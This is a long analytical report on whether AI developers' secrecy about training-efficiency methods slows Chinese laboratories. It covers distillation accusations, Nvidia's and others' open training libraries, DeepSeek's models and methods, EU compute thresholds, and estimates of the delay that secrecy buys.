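On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations in a joint advisory. According to the advisory, Chinese developers had distilled American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Alibaba had also not responded when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked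 about an earlier accusation in June (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

The public replies came mostly from the Chinese government. The foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. The commerce ministry said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July, Beijing had accused American companies of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

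The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method when a company uses it on its own models. The dispute is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use, and denying that distillation is an attack doesn't address either. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other data attached to the requests, in some cases to particular researchers. Outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' advisory and similar reports from OpenAI and Google make it more likely that large-scale distillation took place, but none of them measures how much it improved the Chinese models.

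At least one Chinese company seems to have thought that distillation would have helped. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that this would slow its progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

Developers have begun to make distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99%. The main target is the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. That is a substantial drop, but the model trained on summaries still learned a lot.

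Even a 99% cut might leave enough data to be useful. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 10,000 tokens, about 15 billion tokens would remain after the cut. That is nearly four times what DeepSeek used to distil R1, although tokens without the full reasoning would be less useful. Distillers can also switch to another company's model if its defences are weaker.

### From lag to delay

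How long a secret method delays a follower's models depends on how much less efficient the follower is without it and how fast the follower's effective compute is growing. A one-year lag in methods doesn't necessarily make the follower's models a year late, because it still has the methods that everyone knows and may be adding chips.

The following calculation is an illustration with assumed numbers. Suppose that methods improve by a factor g each year, that the leaders withhold a share s of this progress, and that each withheld method escapes after a lag of τ years. Because efficiency gains multiply, the share applies to the logarithm of progress. The follower is then less efficient than the leaders by a factor of

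P = g^(sτ)

If training methods become 3× more efficient each year and leaders withhold half the progress for one year, a follower needs 3^0.5, or about 1.73, times as much compute as a leader to train an equally good model.

Its effective compute grows each year by g from better methods and by another factor, h, from more or better chips. The time it takes to make up the difference is

delay = ln P / ln(h × g)

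If the follower doubles its hardware every year, its effective compute grows 6× a year and the delay is about 3.7 months. If chip controls keep its hardware constant, its effective compute grows only 3× a year and the delay is six months.

Secrecy buys more time when the follower's hardware is frozen, because the follower then has to wait for better methods, and secrecy lengthens that wait. A follower that is adding chips can compensate for worse methods by using more compute. If its hardware grew 5× a year, about the recent rate for the largest training runs, it would arrive only 2.4 months late.

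| Assumptions | Efficiency disadvantage | Delay if hardware doubles yearly | Delay if hardware is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year, half withheld, 12-month lag | 1.73× | 3.7 months | 6 months |
| Same, but a 4-month lag | 1.20× | 1.2 months | 2 months |
| Same, but a 7-month lag | 1.38× | 2.1 months | 3.5 months |
| Same, but a 24-month lag | 3× | 7.4 months | 12 months |
| Same, but a quarter withheld | 1.32× | 1.8 months | 3 months |
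| Same, but methods improve 10× a year | 3.16× | 4.6 months | 6 months |

With frozen hardware, the delay is the withheld share multiplied by the lag. The rate of progress cancels out, because faster progress puts the follower further behind but also helps it catch up sooner. The large disagreement over how fast methods improve therefore matters little here, but the share and the lag are both hard to measure.

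The withheld share of one half is a guess. Mertens and colleagues found a roughly equal split between private and shared progress for small models, which gives the guess weak support.

A lag of four to seven months, as with o1 and AlphaFold 2, gives a delay of one to three and a half months. The lag could be a year or more for less visible methods. It could also be much shorter, since a chip vendor may publish an equivalent method or a laboratory with few chips may invent one.

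These delays are shorter than the year or more in earlier examples, which assumed that outsiders' methods would keep improving more slowly than the leaders', so the efficiency gap would keep widening. If outsiders instead learn every secret after a fixed lag, the gap stays the same size, because they learn old secrets as fast as the leaders find new ones.

The compute gap delays a follower much longer than secrecy does. A follower with equally good methods but a tenth of the leader's compute, and no way to add hardware, needs about 25 months to reach the leader's current level if methods improve 3× a year. Withholding half of the progress for a year extends this to 31 months, so secrecy adds about a quarter to the delay if chip controls hold. If the follower can double its hardware every year, the total falls to about 19 months, of which secrecy accounts for less than four.

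Distillation shortens the whole delay, but its effect on the part due to secrecy depends on which methods the leaders withhold. Suppose distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three. A follower that trains its own base model would still lack a secret method for more efficient pre-training, so the six extra months from secrecy would remain. But if the secret is a way of teaching a model to reason, the follower can partly replace it by training on the leading model's answers, and secrecy adds less delay. Many of the largest recent gains have come from reasoning, where distillation has worked best.

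## Chip vendors, cloud providers and open frameworks as spreaders of efficiency methods

The delay estimates so far assume that rivals learn a withheld method by rediscovering it, hiring someone who knows it or stealing it. But rivals can get many of the same methods more easily from chip vendors, cloud providers and the maintainers of open software, who publish working code for them. This weakens the fourth premise in the case for secrecy, that firms or states can keep the know-how with frontier developers.

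### Why vendors publish

A chip vendor gains most from an efficiency method when all its customers have it, whereas a model developer gains most while its competitors lack it. If a change in arithmetic lets a chip do twice as much training, the chip is worth more to everyone who knows how to make the change, so the vendor can raise the chip's price or win sales from other chipmakers.

So far, developers have mostly used the compute saved by efficiency methods to train better models, and their largest training runs have kept growing. Chip vendors could lose sales if developers bought fewer chips instead.

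A chip vendor's incentive to publish is strongest for methods that favour its newest product. Nvidia's 4-bit training recipe needs Blackwell chips, so publishing it gives customers a reason to upgrade. Data filters help on any chip, but Nvidia publishes data too, because companies that can build their own models need chips to do it.

Vendors' engineers may see a large customer's private methods, but that customer would stop cooperating if the vendor passed them on. Vendors therefore probably spread mainly methods they invent themselves or find in public papers.

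### Software libraries

Nvidia's *Transformer Engine* is a library of ready-made code that other programs can use for low-precision arithmetic during training. Nvidia promises on the project's page that developers can adopt it "without rewriting a training stack". The library calculates and tracks the scaling factors, which was a large part of what DeepSeek had to program for itself in 2024.

The code also contains know-how that a paper may leave out. In 4-bit training, the scale depends on the largest number left after the Hadamard transform, which spreads out extreme values. Nvidia runs the transform twice, once to find the largest number and once to round, instead of taking the more obvious approach of running it once and storing the results. Repeating the calculation takes less time than moving the results in and out of memory.

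A second library, Megatron Core, divides a training run among chips. It includes routing, load balancing and communication code for sparse models, and can train them at 8-bit or 4-bit precision. Its Parallel Folding feature lets the attention layers and the experts be split among the chips differently. Nvidia published the settings it used to train DeepSeek-V3's design at 1,048 trillion operations a second on each GB200 chip. At that speed, V3's pre-training would take roughly a million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million H800-hours DeepSeek needed, although most of the improvement comes from the newer chip.

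A follower who downloads both libraries gets software that would otherwise take a team of specialists to write. The follower still needs chips, data, a model design and people who can tell when a run is going wrong, since Nvidia warns that the low-precision settings "require careful verification". The libraries probably help small groups most, because large Chinese laboratories already employ specialists who can write such software.

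### Recipes, data and models

Nvidia also releases models along with most of what went into making them. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, it published the trained parameters from before and after post-training, the training recipe, several new datasets and the reinforcement learning environments. The recipe includes the learning-rate schedule and lists the parts of the network that stay in higher precision.

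Some of the datasets are useful on their own. Nvidia took a partly trained model with 3 billion active parameters and trained it on another 100 billion tokens, including a new collection of legal texts and questions. Its average score on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. Repeating this extra training would cost about $2,500 at the rental price and speed assumed earlier. In another test, synthetic questions raised a model's score on the science test GPQA from 30.8 to 41.9. But Nvidia modelled those questions on the training sets of public benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from practice with the format.

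Other developers use this data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the sources of the model's training text, and Nvidia's datasets supply at least 19% of the tokens, counting repeats. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another open model, cites Nvidia's pre-training data, post-training data and reinforcement learning software. Methods and data also spread between countries. Nvidia used Alibaba's Qwen3 models to write or clean much of the new legal data, so developers who train on it are training partly on a Chinese model's output.

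Nvidia has published post-training methods for harder skills as well. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how to train Nemotron 3 Ultra for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The release includes two trained models, the example proofs, the problems for reinforcement learning and the code. It came about 14 months after OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal results, so a follower without its own method had to wait that long for this one.

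Compute is the main thing a follower still lacks. Pre-training Nemotron 3 Ultra on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 4.6 million chip-hours and cost about $9 million. A group with 300 H100s would need 21 months. The resulting model would also be some way behind the frontier. Nvidia reports accuracy on a par with the Chinese open models GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, not with the best closed models. Shan, Quilici and Chen rated Kimi-K2.6 higher than Nemotron 3 Ultra at coding in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (2026).

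### Cloud providers and community frameworks

Cloud providers rent out chips, so they gain when customers can start training quickly. Google publishes MaxText, reference code for training language models on its own TPU chips and Nvidia's. Amazon publishes training code for its Trainium chips, and its researchers released ScalePlan, the planning tool for sparse training mentioned earlier. The Chinese company Baidu, which also runs a cloud service, offers *LoongForge*, a training framework it built on Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

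This code gives customers a tested starting point for the machines they rent. But they still have to pay for the time, and the cloud provider can refuse service or report a suspicious run, so it can control access to its chips even after publishing its code.

Community frameworks have no such control, since anyone can download them and use them on any compatible machine. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, an open framework with its own low-precision library, TorchAO. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, publishes long training guides that describe mistakes made in its own training runs. These descriptions are especially useful to a group that can't afford many failed experiments.

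These projects also cover reinforcement learning, which frontier developers guard closely. In July, LMSYS (2026), an open research group, published 8-bit and 4-bit recipes for it. Reinforcement learning usually needs one program to generate answers and another to adjust the model. If the programs round numbers differently, the algorithm learns from answers from a slightly different model than the one it is adjusting. The LMSYS recipe makes both programs round identically. A follower gets this for free, but still needs a supply of good tasks to train on, and needs Blackwell chips to benefit from the 4-bit version.

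Community developers sometimes support a new model before chip vendors do. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro, two open programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, could immediately run it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's own program could not, because part of its code assumed token vectors of length 4,096 and V4-Pro's have length 7,168. Shan and colleagues' team wrote the fix. This example concerns running models rather than training them, but it suggests that restricting what one vendor publishes would leave other active sources of code.

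### From a DeepSeek paper to an Nvidia library

DeepSeek's 8-bit method for V3, which gives each block of numbers its own scale, shows how quickly a published idea becomes a standard tool.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek describes the method in its V3 report |
| About May 2025 | Nvidia adds it to Transformer Engine for Hopper chips |
| By December 2025 | Nvidia extends it to Blackwell chips |
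| March 2026 | Nvidia recommends it for 8-bit training on Hopper |
| July 2026 | LMSYS describes it as the existing 8-bit recipe in its reinforcement-learning software |

The second date is an estimate because Nvidia's *Release Notes Release 2.3*, which credits the method to the DeepSeek paper, has no date. Releases 2.17 to 2.19 came out monthly from July to September 2026, and counting back at that rate puts 2.3 in May 2025.

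The method took about five months to go from a paper to a library, and Nvidia recommended it about ten months after that. It never became the default on Blackwell. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes Release 2.0*, the default is MXFP8, an open format that uses smaller blocks and that Blackwell's circuits support directly.

Nvidia's 2026 report lists MiniMax-M2 and Ant Group's Ling 2.0 as other large models trained with DeepSeek's method. Both come from Chinese companies, which may have used Nvidia's code or written their own from the paper. Either way, an American vendor was helping to spread a Chinese invention, and American secrecy could not have prevented that.

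Here the vendor made a public method easier to use without revealing a secret. The 4-bit case threatens secrecy more directly because Nvidia developed that recipe itself. Any frontier developer that had privately worked out how to train in 4 bits lost much of its advantage when Nvidia published its recipe in 2025.

### Nvidia's engineers and DeepSeek

Vendors also send engineers to help important customers, and these engineers can pass on skills that code and papers don't convey. The most controversial case is Nvidia's work with DeepSeek. On 28 January 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia.

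Moolenaar said the records showed that Nvidia's technology development staff had helped DeepSeek train much more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". According to an internal report, "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Moolenaar concluded that Nvidia's support had let DeepSeek get near-frontier performance from H800 chips and had undermined export controls. Nvidia sold the H800 in China before US controls covered it in 2023, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

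Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of knowingly helping the Chinese military. DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time, and Moolenaar accepted in his letter that nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor. Nvidia treated it as a civilian customer entitled to standard support. The evidence of military use that Moolenaar cited came later, and included reports that military hospitals and mobilisation planners had adopted DeepSeek's models.

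Nvidia replied that "China has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. In the statement Reuters quoted, Nvidia did not deny helping DeepSeek or describe what its engineers did. Moolenaar's letter quotes Nvidia's reason for the relationship, which was "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel and improve NVIDIA's products".

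The quoted phrase about co-design and the quoted sentence about H800 hours both appear in DeepSeek's V3 report of December 2024, where DeepSeek describes the co-design as its own work. Nvidia's staff may have been summarising that report. Nvidia may still have helped, but the quotations can't show how much its help contributed.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's staff gave DeepSeek technical support | Moolenaar's account of Nvidia's records |
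| V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours | Quoted record, and DeepSeek's published report |
| Nvidia proposed packaging DeepSeek's model for its business customers | Quoted record |
| Nvidia's support caused the gains in training efficiency | Moolenaar's inference |
| Chips sold to civilian buyers in China will inevitably reach military users | Moolenaar's inference |

None of the quoted passages mentions specific code, a fault Nvidia's engineers fixed or how much compute they saved. DeepSeek's paper suggests that DeepSeek did a good deal of the work itself, including the software that corrects the H800's errors in 8-bit sums. Nvidia's stated motive is at least plausible, since it added DeepSeek's 8-bit method to its library a few months later.

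In his letter, Moolenaar recommended restrictions on Chinese AI models in the United States and stricter guidance on who may use H200 chips in China, but did not propose limits on technical support or open libraries.

Hands-on help of this kind is probably available only to customers who buy many chips or have an unusually strong technical reputation. A group renting a few hundred chips would have to rely on public code. On-site engineers also don't guarantee success. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* cites reports from August 2025 that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers present. DeepSeek reportedly blamed unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's software.

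### Huawei's training software

Huawei has the same incentive as Nvidia and a greater need for outside developers because its software is less mature. Its open training toolkit, MindSpeed LLM, supports more than 100 models. Because the toolkit depends on Nvidia's Megatron, Huawei's engineers can adapt many of Nvidia's improvements.

In July 2026, a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Ascend 910C chips. Huawei took part in the project, according to Tom's Hardware. With the public recipe, the chips ran at 11.67% of their peak speed, and communication between them took about half the time. The team raised this to 34.22% in several steps:

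- It used Parallel Folding, from Nvidia's Megatron, to reduce communication in the attention layers.
- It moved some of the data needed for updating parameters to ordinary computer memory, and transferred it in pieces while the chips were calculating.
- It combined many small operations into larger ones, which made one of them nearly nine times as fast.
- It used an AI agent to rewrite and test the slowest pieces of code.

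Together, these changes let the same chips do 2.93 times as much training. For a laboratory that can't add chips, that equals about a year of progress in training methods if they improve 3× a year, or just under six months if they improve 10× a year.

The work also shows why a published method may not transfer directly to different hardware. DeepSeek developed a schedule that overlaps the traffic between experts with other calculations. The Shenzhen team decided against it because it needs too much memory for the Ascend chips. It would also have helped little, because Huawei's fast links had already cut expert traffic to under 8% of the total time. On Nvidia systems, that traffic can take a far larger share before optimisation.

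Post-training is much less demanding than pre-training. The team's test of long-term stability used the smaller V4-Flash model, 128 processors and about 0.84 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on nearly 40,000 times as many tokens. Huawei publishes a pre-training speed for DeepSeek-V3 on 512 processors in MindSpeed LLM's *Training Schemes and Features*, but a speed measurement doesn't show that a run can continue for weeks without failing.

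The Shenzhen team released its prompts and training configurations and plans to release its optimised low-level code separately. Once that code is public, other Ascend users will have a much better starting point for post-training, though they will still lack a public example of a frontier-scale model pre-trained on these chips.

### DeepSeek's code for running models

DeepSeek has released code for Ascend too, but it runs models rather than training them. On 20 October 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, its software for answering users' requests, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it added the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

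DeepSeek also published figures from two hours of operation. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer arrived at about 138 tokens a second after that. Most of the input was cached from earlier requests, so a customer with more varied requests should expect slower service.

DeepInfer could help with training indirectly, although it does not lower the compute needed for pre-training. A laboratory that serves its users on Huawei chips can keep its scarce Nvidia chips for training. Better serving code also reduces the compute needed to generate answers for reinforcement learning.

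### Whether withholding tools would help rival chipmakers

If Nvidia stopped publishing its training software, or the US government restricted it, Chinese laboratories would have more reason to buy from Huawei. The laboratories' engineers would then improve Huawei's software, and the United States would lose some of the influence it has through Nvidia. This objection to withholding the software also suits Nvidia's commercial interests, but it doesn't depend on them.

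There is some evidence that a determined effort can close a software gap quickly. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out, AMD's MI355X chip could run it at only one or two tokens a second per user. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's engineers increased the throughput more than 100-fold in 26 days. They also reported that DeepSeek had designed V4 partly for Huawei's chips. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that Huawei supported the model on the day of its release. But these examples concern running a finished model, which is easier than training one.

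Even for running models, Huawei's software has gaps. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that the Ascend version of vLLM reimplements or overrides large parts of the original and only partially matches the Nvidia version's features. A laboratory that switched to Ascend would lose time adapting its code, which would itself delay its models.

Chip controls already push Chinese laboratories toward Huawei much harder than a lack of software would. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so more demand for Huawei's chips would not immediately give China more compute. But over several years, the extra revenue and engineering effort could help Huawei catch up, and chip controls would then be much less effective.

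Withholding the tools would also have a limited effect, because existing versions would remain available. AMD's documentation explains how to run Nvidia's training code on AMD chips (*What is Stanford Megatron-LM?*, 2026), and Baidu and Huawei have built their own frameworks on that code. A Chinese laboratory with H200s could keep using its current copy of Transformer Engine, which already contains the 8-bit recipe that Nvidia recommends for those chips. It would mainly miss support for newer chips, such as the Rubin generation that Nvidia added in September 2026, and export controls are meant to stop it from getting those chips anyway. Universities and companies that nobody wants to exclude would also lose the updates.

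The objection is therefore fairly strong against closing general-purpose libraries. It is weaker against limiting the help engineers give particular customers, because a vendor can refuse that help to one laboratory without taking anything from the others. Such a limit would mostly affect large laboratories, since small groups rarely get this help.

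## Efficiency methods invented and published by compute-poor labs

Chinese laboratories, the main targets of the chip controls, also invent and publish efficiency methods, as chip vendors do. This is the most serious objection to premise 3, that frontier developers alone hold much of the know-how. OpenAI can try to keep its methods from DeepSeek, but it can't stop DeepSeek from finding methods independently and publishing them.

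Some of these methods are important. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with MLA, which shrinks the record of earlier tokens that a model keeps in memory, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each attempt at a task with other attempts at the same task. According to CSIS, American companies were adapting DeepSeek's new techniques for their own models by early 2025. DeepSeek had some help from Nvidia's engineers, but American developers probably would not have copied the techniques if they had already known them all.

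### Three DeepSeek training runs

DeepSeek publishes its models' active parameter and training token counts. It doesn't publish their training compute in FLOP, even in the V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026), so the figures here are estimates from the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is active parameters and D is training tokens.

| Model | Date | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
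|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 8–16 billion | 45 trillion | 2.2–4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The estimate for V4.1-Flash is a range because the model uses fewer parameters to process a prompt than to generate text. Most prompt tokens go through only the first half of the network, which uses 8 billion parameters, while generated tokens go through both halves and use 16 billion. In training, the model predicts every token, so it probably uses both halves throughout, and the higher estimate is more likely to be right.

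The V3 estimate is consistent with DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million chip-hours. Together they imply that each chip performed about 330 trillion operations a second, a third of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could complete the V4-Pro run in about four weeks. One industry estimate is that DeepSeek has 50,000 chips of the same generation.

V4.1-Flash matters most for the objection, because DeepSeek says its base model is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. The scores in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* mostly support this. V4-Pro did better on 12 of 16 public benchmarks, but half of those gaps were under two points. The largest gap was on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where V4-Pro scored 55.2 and V4.1-Flash scored 42.3. V4.1-Flash did better on HumanEval, a programming test, and at predicting text from DeepSeek's internal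 documents and code.

If the two base models were equally good, DeepSeek would have cut the necessary compute by a factor of about 2.2 in five months, or 7× a year. That rate is probably somewhat too high, given V4-Pro's better scores, but it is consistent with estimates for the whole field.

### Whether V4-Pro crosses the EU threshold

By these estimates, all three pre-training runs used less than 10^25 FLOP. V4-Pro was only 3% below, however, and the EU also counts some of the compute from later stages. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains what developers should include:

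| Include | May leave out |
|---|---|
| Compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, including in fine-tuning | Training the teacher models used in distillation |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded examples | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training any earlier model whose parameters the new one incorporates | Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning |
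| | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Developers should count every operation equally, whatever its precision. This closes the loophole that a discount for 4-bit arithmetic would have created.

Excluding teacher models makes a large difference for V4-Pro. DeepSeek first used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding. It then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of these specialists. DeepSeek could apparently leave out the compute it used to train the specialists, but would have to count the imitation stage.

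In that stage, the final model writes answers, the specialists score them token by token, and the final model learns from the scores. This takes about ten operations per active parameter per token: two for writing, two for scoring and six for learning. If all ten count, about 0.6 trillion tokens would take V4-Pro over the threshold. DeepSeek doesn't say how many tokens it used. The rule of thumb also leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention step. V4-Pro's published dimensions suggest that these add a few percent, which is roughly the whole gap to the threshold.

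V4-Pro therefore probably crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but not by enough to be sure. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could report 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was anywhere from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. V4.1-Flash more clearly falls below the threshold. Even on the higher estimate, its later training would have to use 1.3 times as much countable compute as its pre-training to reach 10^25 FLOP.

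A developer can still release a model that crosses the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model lacks the capabilities the threshold is meant to identify. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### How the Muon optimiser spread

The optimiser Muon is a good example of a method that spread without any leak from a frontier developer. AdamW, the standard optimiser, adjusts the size of the update for each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once:

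1. It adds the latest gradients to a running total of earlier ones, which gives a matrix M.
2. It evens out M. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, by amounts called singular values. Muon pushes all of these close to 1, so that a few dominant directions don't take up most of the update.
3. It rescales the result and subtracts it from the parameters.

To even out M without an expensive exact calculation, Muon first shrinks the matrix so that no singular value is above 1. It then repeats a formula that uses only multiplication and addition, which AI chips do quickly:

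M ← aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M

Each singular value s then becomes a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵. In DeepSeek's version, the first eight rounds use a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. A singular value of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, but then keeps moving between about 0.7 and 1.2. The last two rounds use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which bring the value to almost exactly 1.

Keller Jordan, an independent researcher, and six co-authors introduced the training method Muon in a 2024 blog post. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method beat the previous record for training speed on a small version of GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35. In February 2025, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot published a report on using it for much larger models.

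For V4, DeepSeek adopted two of Moonshot's refinements to Muon. One gradually shrinks the parameters during training, and the other rescales the updates so that settings tuned for AdamW still work. DeepSeek added the last two rounds of the formula. It also added a new way to divide the work among chips, because Muon needs whole matrices and the usual software splits them up. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek began updating the parameters of each attention head separately. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* notes that Zhipu's GLM 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 use the same method.

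The gain from Muon is fairly small. At a rate of 10× a year, a 1.35× improvement equals about seven weeks of progress, and in the comparison of ten optimisers described earlier, the advantage of the best ones shrank as models grew. But many small gains add up. Secrecy at frontier developers would not have slowed this one, because the original post came from outside those companies and Chinese laboratories did much of the work of adapting Muon to large models.

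### How much compute an invention takes

The main reply to the objection is that inventing methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. If so, chip controls should slow a rival's research as well as its training runs, and the rival will depend more on methods others publish.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this by listing 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original papers gave enough detail, it adds up the compute used in each innovation's experiments. It also estimates the total speed of the chips the researchers used.

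Many of the innovations were cheap. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost around $60 at the rental price and speed assumed earlier. The experiments for FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or $900. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute, because they were quicker ways to do the same calculation. Some of these, such as ZeRO, still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO splits a model's parameters, gradients and optimiser values among many chips instead of keeping a full copy on each.

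Barnett then calculated that a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already had enough hardware for this kind of research. The result is unwelcome to Barnett, who thinks slowing AI progress would probably be worthwhile.

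EU-style thresholds restrict this research even less than the caps Barnett considered. A cap would limit all the compute a researcher uses over a period, including for experiments, whereas the EU lets developers exclude exploratory research from a model's compute total.

The study probably underestimates the compute needed to invent a method, because it counts only the experiments reported in papers on successful ideas. If nine out of ten ideas fail, a laboratory may need ten times the compute for each one that works. The original experiments also often used small models, leaving larger tests to others. But researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

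Among innovations that needed significant training compute, the amount required also grew about 2.5× a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, costing about $1.4 million per innovation. The median innovation would need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, somewhat more than the 760 that an overseas data centre can supply to Chinese companies without a licence. A large Chinese laboratory could still run experiments of this size, but would have to choose them more carefully. A group with a few hundred chips could test very few ideas at that scale.

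### Whether frontier developers invent more

Epoch AI thinks compute-poor labs probably invent fewer efficiency methods than the leaders do. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a company with ten times the compute can test many more ideas and check whether they still work at large scale. It can also pay researchers more and run more copies of its best models to help them. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

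Labs with less compute also have some advantages in finding efficiency methods. A shortage of chips gives their researchers a strong reason to look for savings, and an unusual design is less risky when the final training run is small. A frontier developer would lose far more money if a new method failed in its largest run, so it may prefer methods it already trusts. These advantages probably don't outweigh a tenfold difference in compute, but they help explain why DeepSeek has found methods that better-funded rivals missed.

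DeepSeek has also relied heavily on other people's work. It developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for V3, and that count may overstate its contribution, because companies tend to cite their own research. If everyone else had kept their methods secret, V3 would have been much harder to build. But most of those methods were already public, and secrecy now can protect only new ones.

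Even if Epoch AI is right about who invents more, publication by compute-poor laboratories weakens the effect of secrecy. In the earlier calculation of delay, if leaders withhold half of all progress for a year, a follower that can't add chips is six months late. If compute-poor laboratories soon find and publish half of what the leaders withheld, the delay falls to three months. The leaders would still be ahead and could still have invented most of the methods.

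### How far behind Chinese labs are

DeepSeek estimated in April that V4-Pro's performance on standard reasoning tests was about 3 to 6 months behind the best closed models. It based this on V4-Pro scoring slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lag includes the effects of both secrecy and having fewer chips. Unless DeepSeek would otherwise have overtaken those models, secrecy can't have delayed it by more than 3 to 6 months on these tests.

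The gap is wider on some harder tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes scientific work that requires expert knowledge, V4.1-Flash scored 31.2%, compared with 39.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.8% for Anthropic's Opus 5 (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*). Frontier developers may therefore have a larger lead in the kinds of work where a capable model could be most dangerous.

It is also hard to know how much of China's progress comes from better methods. Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 attracted attention for coming close to the best American models with comparatively little compute. But a White House official said that Moonshot had built it by using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models, according to Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive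 disagreed. If the official is right, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence that clever methods can make up for a lack of chips.

Moonshot itself seems to think it needs the chips. In November 2026, it dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the United States announced its rule on remote access, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the H100 price and speed assumed earlier, $150 million would buy about 10^26 FLOP, enough for ten runs the size of V4-Pro's pre-training.

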